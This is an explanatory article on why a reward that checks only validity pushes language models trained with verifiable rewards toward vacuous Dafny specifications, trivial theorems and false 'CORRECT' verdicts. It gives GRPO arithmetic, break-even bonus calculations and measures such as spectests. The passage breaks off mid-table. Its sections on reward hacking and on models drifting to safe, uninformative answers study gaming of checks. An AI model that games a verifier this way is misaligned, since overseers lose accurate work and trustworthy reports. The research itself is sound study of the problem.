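# When a reward checks only validity: valid but uninformative outputs in code, proof and specification generation

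## What a verifier checks and what it leaves open

A verifier is a program, such as a proof checker, program verifier or test suite, that accepts or rejects an output by a fixed rule. Developers of large language models use verifiers to grade model outputs and, in training, to decide which outputs earn a reward. An output that passes the check is valid, but it can still be uninformative. A formal description of a program may pass because it would be true of any program, and a formal version of a theorem may pass even though it means something other than what the theorem's author intended.

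*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a short method called Max, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Max scans an array of natural numbers and returns the largest, or −1 if the array is empty. A programmer attaches a specification to such a method, which formally states what the method must do. Preconditions, written with the keyword `requires`, restrict the inputs, and postconditions, written with `ensures`, restrict the result. Dafny turns the code and the specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver proves them, the method "verifies", meaning that every run that starts from a permitted input ends in a permitted result.

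The same code for Max verifies against all three of these specifications:

| Specification | Results it permits for [3,1,4,1,5] | Results it permits for an empty array |
|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | any integer | any integer |
| Precondition: the array is not empty. Postcondition: the result is at least every element | 5 or any larger integer | any integer, since the precondition excludes this input |
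| The result is −1 for an empty array; otherwise it is an element of the array and at least every element | 5 | −1 |

The specification `ensures true` is vacuous, meaning it holds whatever the program does, so a method that always returned 7 would satisfy it. The specification in the middle row only bounds the result from below, so it accepts 100 as an answer for [3,1,4,1,5], even though it looks much more like a description of a maximum. Its precondition is also a defect, because the code handles empty arrays and the proof succeeds without the restriction. (*ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) presents a tool built to detect unnecessary preconditions, among other weaknesses.) Only the specification in the last row fully determines what Max does.

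Human reviewers can miss weak specifications. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, re-examined Dafny specifications that reviewers had labelled strong. One, for a method that finds the greatest difference between any two elements of a list, required only that the result be no smaller than any such difference, so a result that was too large would also satisfy it.

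A weak specification also causes problems when the code is correct. When one method calls another, Dafny checks the call using only the called method's specification, not its body. If a caller needs the result of Max to be an element of the array, Dafny cannot prove this from the middle specification, even though the code always returns one.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier's check of each output determines the reward, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) presents RLVR as a replacement for human preference judgements, which are subjective and expensive to collect. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, a final stage of RLVR raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%. Word problems suit the method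 because each has one numerical answer, so a passing answer has little room to be uninformative, while a specification has far more.

Most RLVR systems, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model*, use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Some older methods train a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it: the algorithm samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another. The score of output *i*, which the literature calls its advantage, is

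Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If four outputs receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the outputs with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the reward depends only on verification, `ensures true` and the full specification of Max would get the same advantage within a group.

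### Validity and strength as sets

Huang and colleagues compare two sets. For a deterministic program, P is the set of all input-output pairs the program produces, and S is the set of all pairs a specification admits. A specification admits the pair (x, y) if the implication "precondition holds for x ⇒ postcondition holds for x and y" is true. The specification is valid for the program when S contains all of P. It is strong when S contains little besides P, and it is an exact description of the program when the two sets are equal.

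For Max, the pair ([3,1,4,1,5], 5) lies in P and in all three versions of S. The pair ([3,1,4,1,5], 100) lies outside P, but both the vacuous specification and the middle one admit it. The pair ([], 99) also lies outside P, but the middle specification admits it because its precondition is false for an empty array, and an implication with a false premise is true. So S can grow because the postcondition is too weak or because the precondition is too strong. At the extremes, `ensures true` and `requires false` each make S the set of all pairs, and every program verifies against either.

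A successful run of Dafny proves that P lies inside S, but it doesn't show how much else S contains. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re:Form* that Dafny's verifier may fail to confirm some valid specifications but never accepts an invalid one. A verifier with this guarantee can still accept `ensures true`. This problem therefore differs from that of a verifier accepting invalid output, which Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model as noise in the reward.

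*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives a second definition of strength, which nearly agrees with the set picture. It calls a specification strong if some input satisfies the precondition and every such input has exactly one allowed output. A specification is weak if some input that satisfies the precondition has more than one allowed output. Because this definition covers only inputs that satisfy the precondition, a specification of Max that required a non-empty array and fixed the result exactly would count as strong, while in the set picture it would still leave the empty array open. The paper reserves "vacuous" for preconditions that no input can satisfy, so `ensures true` on its own counts as weak, not vacuous.

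The words "sound" and "complete", which most papers use for these properties, are even more confusing. Huang and colleagues call a specification sound if it allows everything the program does, and complete if it allows nothing else. The meanings are almost swapped in *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of programming tasks in the proof language Lean, and in *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for specifications in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. The papers also differ in what they compare a specification with.

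| Work | Yardstick | "Sound" | "Complete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | the given program | admits all the program's behaviour | admits no other behaviour |
| Lahiri | tests with correct outputs | accepts the correct outputs | rejects altered, wrong outputs |
| Ye and colleagues | a reference specification | only correct programs satisfy it | all correct programs satisfy it |
| Agarwal and colleagues | the informal problem | accepts only pairs that the problem allows | accepts all pairs that the problem allows |

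Even the two works in the lower half of the table define soundness and completeness differently for preconditions. One task in VERINA is to remove the element at index k from an array. The valid indices of a five-element array run from 0 to 4, so a generated precondition that requires k < size − 1 wrongly excludes index 4. Ye and colleagues call that precondition unsound because it makes the specification easier for an incorrect program to satisfy. It is incomplete under the definitions of Agarwal and colleagues because it rejects a valid input.

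The terms "validity" and "strength" avoid the clash. A specification is valid if the given program provably satisfies it, and stronger if it rules out more wrong behaviours. Faithfulness, a separate property, is agreement with what the author of a program or theorem meant, and it needs a third set.

### Two gaps

The third set, I, is the behaviour somebody intended. A weak specification leaves a gap between S and P. There can also be a gap between P and I, and strengthening a specification to fit the program does not close it. Suppose Max had a reversed comparison and returned the smallest element. The specification "the result is an element, and no element is smaller" would then be valid and strong, but it would record the bug as correct behaviour. Huang and colleagues state that their notions are relative to the program, and they do not try to infer an intention that the code does not contain.

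In *Seeking Specifications*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) tested what a model does when a program's behaviour differs from what was intended. They put subtle bugs into 50 short C programs and asked DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for formal specifications. One program was meant to check whether a string is a palindrome, but its right-hand index started one place too far along, so it compared the first character with the null character that ends a C string. The model identified the mistake but concluded that the user wanted annotations for the code as given, so it specified the faulty behaviour.

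Granberry and colleagues found a statement to the same effect in every reasoning trace they examined. Misunderstanding the program was seldom the cause. The model misjudged a program's purpose only three times in nearly 600 generations, though it was much worse at noticing bugs in the harder, famous algorithms (9 of 30) than in standard textbook ones (47 of 60). When the researchers changed the prompt to mention possible bugs and ask for the intended behaviour, the specifications came closer to that behaviour. The paper's introduction says that models almost always target intended behaviour, but this seems to be true only with the changed prompt. The analysis is qualitative and covers one model, so it shows that the second gap can remain even when a model is fully aware of the bug, but not how often this happens in general.

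The user's intention can also allow more outputs than the program produces. Lahiri considers a method that returns the elements two arrays have in common. One test expects [4,5], but [5,4] is also correct. A specification that permits both orders is weak relative to a program that returns only one of them, but it is faithful to the request, so the strongest specification is not always the best one. A tool cannot determine by itself whether a specification is right. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only authority on this, because the intention exists only in the user's mind.

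### Where weakness enters

How much of this a model can influence depends on which text it writes and which text somebody else has fixed.

In Re:Form and SpecRL, the model receives finished code and writes a specification, and the verifier checks the code against that specification. A specification can therefore pass even if its postcondition is too loose or its precondition too strict, and it can also reproduce any bug in the code. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) gives a small example. In separate attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several different postconditions for one method, including one so weak that it allowed results below −1. The method body verified every time, and only tests exposed the incorrect postconditions.

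When the model instead writes code or a proof for a specification that somebody else supplies, any weakness in the specification is there before the model starts, and the model can only use it or leave it alone. Silva and colleagues describe a method that should count how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the count be non-negative, so a body consisting of the single assignment `result := 0` verifies. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original code returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

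The same thing happened with IronFleet, a distributed system whose developers had proved it correct in Dafny. The specification did not require the system to execute each request exactly once, although the code did so. Silva and colleagues recount an earlier study in which researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, and the modified system still verified.

A test suite is also a fixed check of this kind, but it examines only finitely many inputs. For proofs, the supplied text is the theorem statement. The proof checker confirms that the statement follows from the axioms, but proving a trivial statement achieves little.

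In the third arrangement, the model translates a statement in ordinary language into a formal one, a task known as autoformalization. There may be no program to check the result against. A verifier can confirm that the formal version is well formed, but this is a low bar because the version may still not be faithful to the original statement. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible errors with a search problem: given a sorted array and a number, return the first position at which the number occurs, or −1 if it is absent. For the array [10,20,20,20,30] and the number 20, the answer is position 1, counting from 0. A postcondition that omits the word "first" also accepts position 3. A precondition that checks only the length of the array allows unsorted arrays. A precondition can also be too strict. If it requires each element to be strictly larger than the one before, it rejects this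 valid array because 20 repeats. A postcondition that is too weak may let a wrong program verify, and one that is too strong may make a correct program fail.

Ordinary language is also ambiguous. "Remove duplicates" from [1,2,3,2,4] could mean [1,2,3,4] or [1,3,4], and each reading has an exact formal specification. Lahiri's 2024 paper reports that GPT-4 took the first reading for a task whose author meant the second.

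Some systems have the model write both the code and the specification from a description in ordinary language, so nothing formal is fixed in advance. In one such set-up, researchers kept GPT-4's outputs whenever the generated code verified against the generated specification. Lahiri objects that a model could satisfy that condition with `ensures true` and any code. In VERINA, Ye and colleagues guard against this by requiring a proof that the generated code meets a human-checked reference specification, which the model cannot change to suit its code.

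## Theory: why a reward for validity alone does not favour informative outputs

A reward for validity alone gives `ensures true` the same score as a valid, complete specification, so equal scores would not push training towards either. Training still tends towards weak outputs because a specification with more content can be wrong in more ways, which makes it more likely to fail.

### Weakening keeps a valid output valid

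Dropping a clause from a specification's postcondition can only enlarge S, the set of input-output pairs it admits, and so can adding a clause to the precondition. If S contained P, the program's own pairs, before the change, it still does afterwards. An ideal verifier, which accepts all valid specifications and nothing else, therefore accepts the weakened version whenever it accepts the original:

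if S ⊆ S′, then Pr(S′ passes) ≥ Pr(S passes).

The same holds for other kinds of output. A theorem with an extra hypothesis follows from the theorem without it, and a test with one fewer assertion still passes on correct code.

Suppose a model writes specifications with four postcondition clauses, and each clause is valid with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The verifier then accepts the whole specification with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A model that kept only one clause would pass 80% of the time, and a model that wrote only `true` would always pass. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, these pass rates are also the expected rewards.

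Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misunderstands a program will probably get several clauses wrong. All four clauses would pass together 80% of the time if their errors always coincided, and 20% of the time if they never did. However the errors overlap, the four clauses together can't pass more often than any one of them does alone.

Philosophers of science recognised this conflict long before machine learning. Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that the more a statement rules out, the less probable it is, so anyone who wanted only high probability would end up with tautologies. Isaac Levi, in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), treated deciding what to accept as a matter of weighing the risk of error against the value of information.

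Real verifiers are imperfect, which can work for or against strong specifications. Dafny fails to prove some valid specifications, and a longer postcondition usually gives its solver more to prove. But a clause can also help a proof. Dafny assumes that a recursive method's postcondition holds after each recursive call, so removing one clause may make the others unprovable. If a method's specification is weak, the methods that call it may also fail to verify, which lowers the reward if the check covers the whole program.

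The argument also applies only when the model can weaken its output. If the theorem is given and the model supplies only the proof, the proof just has to be valid.

### How GRPO treats a vacuous pass

If one vacuous specification in a GRPO group of four passes and three informative ones fail, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The vacuous specification gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each informative one gets −0.58. Training then makes the vacuous specification more likely and the other three less likely, even if each of those had only one faulty clause.

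If all four specifications in the group pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, whether the specifications are full, vacuous or a mixture. Once a model passes reliably with weak specifications, the reward does not push it towards stronger ones.

Suppose instead that the group holds two vacuous and two full specifications, and one of the full ones fails. The three that pass each get +0.58 and the one that fails gets −1.73, so the full specifications average −0.58 and the vacuous ones +0.58. The failure lowers the average for the full specifications, and nothing offsets it because a full specification that passes gets no more than a vacuous one.

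GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. If a model never wrote anything weaker than its four clauses, the same reward would train it to get them right. But an occasional specification that leaves out the clause most likely to fail is enough to start the drift towards weaker specifications, even if the model never writes `true`.

### How large a bonus for strength must be

An obvious remedy is to reward strength as well. Let a valid output earn a + b·s, where s is its strength on a scale from 0 to 1, and let an invalid output earn nothing. A vacuous specification then always earns a. A full specification has s = 1 and earns a + b with probability p, so its expected reward is higher only if

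p(a + b) > a, or equivalently b > a(1 − p)/p.

At p = 0.41, b must exceed 1.44a. A bonus as large as the basic reward for validity would not be enough.

Even when a full specification scores higher than a vacuous one, a partial specification may score higher than both. The next table shows the case a = 1, on the assumption that each of the four clauses adds a quarter to the strength.

| Clauses kept | Chance of passing | Expected reward, b = 0 | Expected reward, b = 1.5 | Expected reward, b = 5 |
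|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (`true`) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.09 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.02 | 2.46 |

With b = 1.5, the full specification earns a slightly higher expected reward than `true`, but a specification with two clauses earns the most. Adding the fourth clause multiplies the chance of passing by 0.8 and raises the reward for a pass from a + 0.75b to a + b, so it increases the expected reward only if b exceeds 4a.

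Setting a to zero avoids the problem, because a vacuous output then earns nothing and any positive p is enough to favour informative outputs. One of the two rewards that Yan and colleagues designed comes close to this, since an output earns it only if Dafny can prove the output at least as strong as a reference specification. The drawback is that feedback becomes sparse. If full specifications pass only 5% of the time, all four outputs in a group fail 81% of the time, and GRPO gets no training signal from that group.

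The break-even condition compares expected rewards. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that this is the right comparison for a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. With this version, in every group that contains both a safe and a risky output, the expected update favours whichever has the higher expected reward.

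Dividing by the standard deviation changes the threshold. In the earlier group of one vacuous and three full specifications, if all three full ones pass, they each get +0.58 and the vacuous one gets −1.73. If all three fail, the signs are reversed. The size of the bonus b affects these values only when some full specifications pass and others fail. Averaged over all outcomes at p = 0.41, the break-even point for this group is about b = 2.6a instead of 1.44a. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that on one of their models the division would instead lower the threshold, because groups in which every risky attempt succeeded would outweigh the rest. They did not train with the division, so this prediction is untested.

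### How the balance moves during training

The condition also assumes that p is fixed and that each prompt is separate from the others. Bottman and Oblomkov ran training experiments in which neither assumption held.

The tasks ask for verdicts rather than specifications, but the rewards have the same structure. In one task, a model reads a Python function and answers CORRECT or BUGGY. CORRECT always earns a fixed reward, without any check, while BUGGY earns a reward only if the model also supplies an input on which the function fails. On a buggy program, CORRECT is therefore the safe answer, much like `ensures true`, although it is false rather than just uninformative. A second task uses Datalog, a simple logic language of facts and rules, and a third uses school mathematics problems with "I don't know" as the safe answer.

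The paper's prediction depends on the ratio of the risky answer's expected reward to the guaranteed reward. For specifications this ratio is p(a + b)/a, and the break-even condition requires it to exceed 1. In seven combinations of task and model, no run that started with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which the paper defines as at most 20% honest answers on the relevant cases.

Runs whose ratio started slightly below 1 sometimes recovered because the success rate rose. In one Datalog set-up with a starting ratio of 0.95, four runs drifted towards the safe answer, then returned to 68–85% honest answers. Their success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. In four control runs, the risky answer was rewarded at random, with the same average as at the start, so the model gained nothing by improving, and all four runs collapsed. For the four-clause specification,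 a bonus of 1.3a gives a starting ratio of 0.94. The ratio would pass 1 if training raised p from 0.41 to 0.44 before the model stopped writing full specifications.

Training on correct programs, for which CORRECT is the right answer, also made the models more likely to answer CORRECT on buggy programs. At a ratio of 1.25, a coding model with 3 billion parameters went from flagging 66% of buggy programs to flagging none, and it was flagging only 39% when training stopped. Something similar could happen in specification writing if the training set included many programs for which a loose specification is the right one.

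Too large a reward caused a different failure. At a ratio of 3, two code models flagged 93% and 87% of the buggy programs, but they labelled only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. Starting with a large reward and reducing it later helped. In three Datalog runs with this schedule, the model ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% in three runs that used the lower reward from the start.

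All the models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The runs locate each threshold only within a range, and most of the endpoints rest on a single run each. The experiments support using the break-even condition as a reasonable guide to designing a reward, but not as a precise boundary. They do not show whether specification writing behaves the same way.

### A formal definition of hackability

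Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when a reward can mislead training at all. They compare a proxy reward, which training uses, with the true reward, which expresses what somebody wants. A policy is a rule for choosing outputs, possibly at random, and J is a policy's expected reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

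J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

A reward can be incomplete without being hackable. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Counting the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, even though it still omits the kitchen.

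For specifications, let the proxy be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let the true reward be the strength of a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. If every output's verdict is certain, the proxy never ranks an output above one with a higher true reward, because no invalid output has a higher true reward than a valid one and all valid outputs tie on the proxy. If outputs pass only some of the time, the proxy can rank a policy above one with a higher true reward. For example, a policy that always writes the vacuous specification `ensures true` scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, while a policy that writes full specifications with a 41% pass rate scores 0.41 on both.

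Skalse and colleagues prove a general result about such reversals. If all stochastic policies are possible, two rewards avoid reversals only if one of them is constant or they rank all policies identically. A bonus for strength may therefore only change where the reversals occur. With b = 1.5a, full specifications that pass 41% of the time score higher than vacuous ones, but those that pass 30% of the time still score lower, despite their higher true reward. With a = 0, the proxy is proportional to the true reward and the reversals disappear, provided the measure of strength is accurate.

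The definition is conservative, as the paper acknowledges. It requires only that a harmful pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from one to the other. By this definition a pass/fail reward is exploitable in principle, but only experiments can show how often models exploit it.

### Cases that a checker cannot tell apart

Any bonus for strength needs a source of information about strength. Bottman and Oblomkov argue that a checker's verdict may not provide that information. Suppose a model answers that a Datalog goal follows from the given rules and attaches a faulty proof. The answer may be correct but unproved, or it may be a bluff because the goal does not follow. In both cases the result is a positive answer with a rejected proof, so any reward computed from that result must be the same. A better checker would not separate the cases, because that requires a label that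 records whether the goal follows.

The argument applies directly to intentions, because the verifier gives the same verdict on a given specification even if two people want different things from the code. The verdict from an ordinary Dafny run also cannot, on its own, measure a specification's strength relative to the code. But whether S lies inside P is a formal question, so additional proofs or tests can provide evidence about it.

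### Hallucination, breadth and trivia

A line of work on language generation studies a similar conflict without rewards. Here a "language" is a set of acceptable strings. The true language is hidden, but it belongs to a known list of candidates. A generator sees more and more examples from the true language and must produce new strings that belong to it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved that, for every countable list of candidates, some generator eventually succeeds. However, their algorithm sacrifices breadth to avoid mistakes, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) explains. That paper's extreme example is a model that only ever outputs "I am a language model". This model never hallucinates, but its output is about as uninformative as the specification `ensures true`.

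Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for most lists of candidate languages, a large class of generators cannot both avoid invalid strings and eventually cover the whole language. For example, let one candidate be all whole numbers, and let the others each contain all the even numbers plus the odd numbers up to some limit. Any finite set of examples from the even numbers and odd numbers fits both the full set and a candidate with a high enough limit. A generator that outputs every whole number will produce invalid outputs if there is a limit, and one that leaves out the odd numbers above some point will miss infinitely many members if there is none. If the generator also sees negative examples, which are strings outside the language, it can achieve both goals for any countable list.

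Later papers measure the trade-off more finely. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure breadth as density, which is roughly the share of the language that a generator produces in the long run. Earlier algorithms could have a density of zero, and the paper gives one whose density is always positive. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows errors at a fixed rate. It shows that for every combination of error rate and density, there is a collection of languages for which a generator can achieve that combination but nothing stricter. It is still an open question when a generator can gain breadth by making more errors.

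Breadth is a property of everything a generator produces, while strength is a property of a single output, so these results apply to specifications only by analogy. They also recognise just two kinds of output, right and wrong. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, add a third kind by separating the set F of formally valid statements from a smaller set H of valuable ones:

| Output | Where it lies |
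|---|---|
| Hallucination | outside F |
| Trivial | in F but outside H |
| Valuable | in H and not yet in the examples seen |

As an example of a trivial statement, the paper gives an equation that combines Euler's identity, the golden ratio, the gamma function and the zeta function. A short script generated it and a machine verified it, but it is only a complicated way of writing 1 + 1 = 2.

In the paper's model, the generator can ask a perfect proof checker whether any given statement is in F, but it learns about H only from examples, which represent the mathematical literature. Li and colleagues prove that, if the goal is to produce all the remaining valuable statements and nothing else, the checker helps only to identify F. If two candidates for H lie in the same F, the checker gives the same answers for both, so only the examples can distinguish them. Negative examples, as in the theorem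 by Kalavasis and colleagues, would help, but the generator would need examples of valid statements that are worthless, and the checker can only rule out statements outside F.

The checker is still useful because it lets a generator output every valid statement that it has not yet seen, which covers all the remaining valuable statements and includes no false ones. Li and colleagues construct a collection for which no generator can guarantee this without a checker. The generator still makes errors when it has a checker, but they are trivial statements instead of false ones.

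### The price of covering unrecorded value

The paper's main result concerns coverage, the share of all valuable statements that a generator eventually produces, not counting those it had already seen as examples. Let α be the share of valuable statements that the literature ever records. For one family of cases, the best guaranteed coverage is α/2 if the generator may produce only finitely many trivial statements, and 1 − α/2 if it may produce infinitely many.

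If α = 0.6, the literature eventually records 60 of every 100 valuable statements. In the worst case, an adversary controls the order in which these appear and keeps listing the next one that the generator could have claimed. The adversary and the generator split the 60 about evenly, so the generator gets about 30.

The other 40 in every 100 never appear in the literature. The generator cannot determine from the examples alone whether these statements are valuable, or the literature is already complete and they are trivial. If it may produce only finitely many trivial statements, it can produce only finitely many of these. They make up a negligible share in the long run, so its coverage stays at 0.30. If it can keep producing them indefinitely, it eventually produces them all, and its coverage is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70.

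These attempts can be rare. The paper's generator makes them only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 1,000 times in the first million rounds, or 0.1% of its output. It still reaches the higher limit because the attempts never stop. A builder could also keep all the output in an archive and publish a filtered selection, but the filter would need its own information about value.

Some collections do not require trivial statements. Li and colleagues describe a structured family in which a single well-chosen example rules out every smaller candidate, and a generator can learn to produce exactly the valuable statements.

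*Flood and Harvest* is a preprint, and its limits are worst-case guarantees for generators that run forever with unlimited computing power. The upper limit of 1 − α/2 also depends on how the literature relates to the candidates, and nobody knows α for real mathematics. The model contains no rewards or training, so it cannot be used to predict how often a model trained with RLVR will produce trivial statements. The coverage limits do not depend on the checker, since that part of the paper assumes the generator already knows F. A simpler result is the most relevant to reward design. If two ideas of what is valuable share the same valid statements, the checker gives identical answers under both, so no number of queries will show which one is right.

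## Measuring program specifications against a reference

A verifier's verdict does not show how strong a specification is, so a measure of strength has to compare the specification with something else. Researchers have compared specifications with reference specifications, with outputs the program cannot produce, and with deliberately faulty copies of the program. Most of these measures are meaningful only when validity is checked separately.

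### Spec superiority

Yan and colleagues compare each generated specification with a reference, meaning a specification they treat as correct. They count the generated one as superior if it is at least as strong as the reference, so a tie is enough. Dafny has to prove two implications:

- **Precondition check:** reference precondition ⇒ generated precondition.
- **Postcondition check:** reference precondition ⇒ (generated postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition).

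The precondition check tests whether the generated specification covers every input the reference covers. The postcondition check tests whether, on those inputs, the generated specification forbids every result the reference forbids. The spec superiority rate is the share of generated specifications that pass both checks.

Suppose the reference for Max, the method that finds an array's maximum, is its full specification: the result is −1 if the array is empty, and otherwise an array element that is greater than or equal to every element. This reference has no precondition, which is equivalent to the precondition `true`.

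| Generated specification | Precondition check | Postcondition check | Does Max verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | passes | fails | yes |
| Non-empty array; result at least every element | fails | fails | yes |
| `requires false`, with the full postcondition | fails | passes | yes |
| `ensures false` | passes | passes | no |
| The full specification | passes | passes | yes |

The precondition check catches `requires false` because the reference permits some inputs and `false` permits none. The specification `ensures false` passes the postcondition check because a false statement implies everything: it permits no results at all, so it can't permit one that the reference forbids. But Max does return a result, so the method fails to verify. An ordinary verification run is therefore still necessary. It shows that the program's behaviour P lies inside the generated specification's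 set, and the two implications show that this set lies inside the reference's:

P ⊆ S_generated ⊆ S_reference.

The postcondition check ignores inputs outside the reference precondition, so a specification doesn't lose credit for covering more cases. Suppose the reference for Max required a non-empty array, and its postcondition required only that the result be an element of the array and at least as large as every element. The full specification permits −1 for an empty array, but the reference postcondition does not, since an empty array has no elements. If the check included empty arrays, the full specification would fail because of the additional case it covers.

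Huang and colleagues use a simpler version that checks only whether the generated specification implies the reference. If each specification stands for the whole condition "precondition ⇒ postcondition", as in the paper's set definition, this is the inclusion S_generated ⊆ S_reference. The two versions disagree only if the reference permits every result for some input it covers. For example, if the reference is `ensures true`, the specification in the second row passes the single implication because anything implies `true`, but fails the precondition check because it excludes empty arrays.

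Yan and colleagues applied the measure to models they had not trained, using 512 programs translated from Python. GPT-4o's output compiled for 47.7% of the programs, verified for 12.1% and was at least as strong as the reference for 7.0%. If all the specifications that were at least as strong as the reference verified, about four in ten of the verified ones were weaker than the reference, or Dafny could not prove that they were at least as strong. Five Qwen-Coder models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters produced output that verified for only 1.2% to 3.7% of the programs and was at least as strong as the reference for at most 0.4%. Most of their output did not compile, so these figures provide little evidence about whether the models favour weak specifications.

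The measure depends on the quality of its reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references in this experiment, and the pipeline kept a reference once the annotated program verified. People designed the prompts and spot-checked the results, but they did not write or review each specification. Verification cannot detect a weak specification, so a reference could pass and still be weak.

Dafny's solver may also fail to prove a true implication, and then a specification that deserves credit gets none. Some pairs of specifications cannot be ranked because each rules out results that the other permits. For example, neither "the result is an element of the array" nor "the result is at least as large as every element" is superior to the other, though both may be useful.

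Even a printed example can be hard to judge by eye. As printed, one generated specification should fail the postcondition check, though Yan and colleagues call it strictly stronger than its reference. The method it specifies finds a princess in a square grid. The reference has the precondition that the grid contains a princess and the postcondition that the result is her position. The generated specification lacks that precondition. Its postcondition clauses require that there is no princess if both coordinates of the result are −1, and that the position contains one if neither is −1. Neither clause restricts a result with exactly one coordinate equal to −1, so the generated specification permits (−1, 0), which the reference forbids.

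### Spectests

Huang and colleagues compare the generated specification with what the program does, not with a reference specification. A spectest pairs an input with an output that the program cannot produce for that input, so a strong specification should reject the pair.

To build a suite of spectests, a language model proposes five inputs for a method, including edge cases. The system runs the method on each input and records the output. The model then suggests three wrong outputs per input, such as off-by-one values that a weak specification might permit. Since the methods are deterministic, the program can never produce these wrong outputs for the same input. After the system removes duplicates and tests that don't run, an average of about 10 to 13 spectests remain per program. The 58,256 spectests for 5,002 programs cost about $250 in model calls.

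To score a specification, the system turns it into a function that evaluates "precondition ⇒ postcondition" on a given pair. The score is the share of spectests for which this function returns false. The next table shows four spectests for Max. The weak specification has the precondition that the array is not empty and the postcondition that the result is at least as large as every element. The stronger one has no precondition and adds to the postcondition that, if the array is not empty, the result is one of its elements.

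| Input | True output | Altered output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 5 | 14 (the sum) | accepts | rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |
| **Score** | | | **1/4** | **3/4** |

Both specifications accept 99 as the result for an empty array. The weak one does so because its precondition is false for that input, and the stronger one because it has no clause covering it. Adding "the result is −1 if the array is empty" to the stronger specification would bring its score to 4/4.

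Unlike spec superiority, this score gives partial credit, but it depends on which wrong outputs are in the suite. If the three altered outputs for [3,1,4,1,5] had all been smaller than 5, the weak specification would have rejected all three and scored 3/4 instead of 1/4. To make this less likely, Huang and colleagues look for wrong outputs that the program's existing specification still permits. They then use a second language model to examine the results for weaknesses that the suite may have missed. This makes the suites harder than random ones, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a specification rules out 60% of all wrong behaviour. The suites are also finite, and they acknowledge that a perfect score doesn't prove accuracy.

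The approach also leaves out many programs. It runs the specification as code, which is impossible if, for example, the specification makes a statement about all integers. This requirement removed 17% of the programs that reached this stage in the largest dataset. An earlier step, which isolates a method to test, removed many more, and only 4,663 of the original 15,906 programs remained. Dafny could check the spectests by proof instead of running them, but on ten sample programs this took eight times as long on average.

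Huang and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on 232 long programs derived from programming contests. On a single attempt, GPT-5.1's output verified 11.1% of the time and its specifications rejected 19.6% of the spectests. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 7.0% and 13.5%. These rejection rates do not show how strong the valid specifications were, because the score seems to include specifications that failed verification. In one comparison, a model trained without a reward for verification got the highest rejection rate, even though its output verified less often than before that training. Spectests need a validity check for the same reason spec superiority does, since `ensures false` would reject every spectest.

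### When the reference is weak

The two measures disagree on the method findItem, another example from Huang and colleagues. The method searches a list for an object with a given name and returns a Boolean called `found`. The reference postcondition requires that a matching object exist if `found` is true. It does not restrict the case where `found` is false, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it.

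The suite has eight spectests. In two, no object matches and the altered result is true. In the other six, an object matches and the altered result is false. The match is at the start of the list in three of these and later in the rest.

| Specification | No match (2 tests) | Match at the start (3 tests) | Match later (3 tests) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
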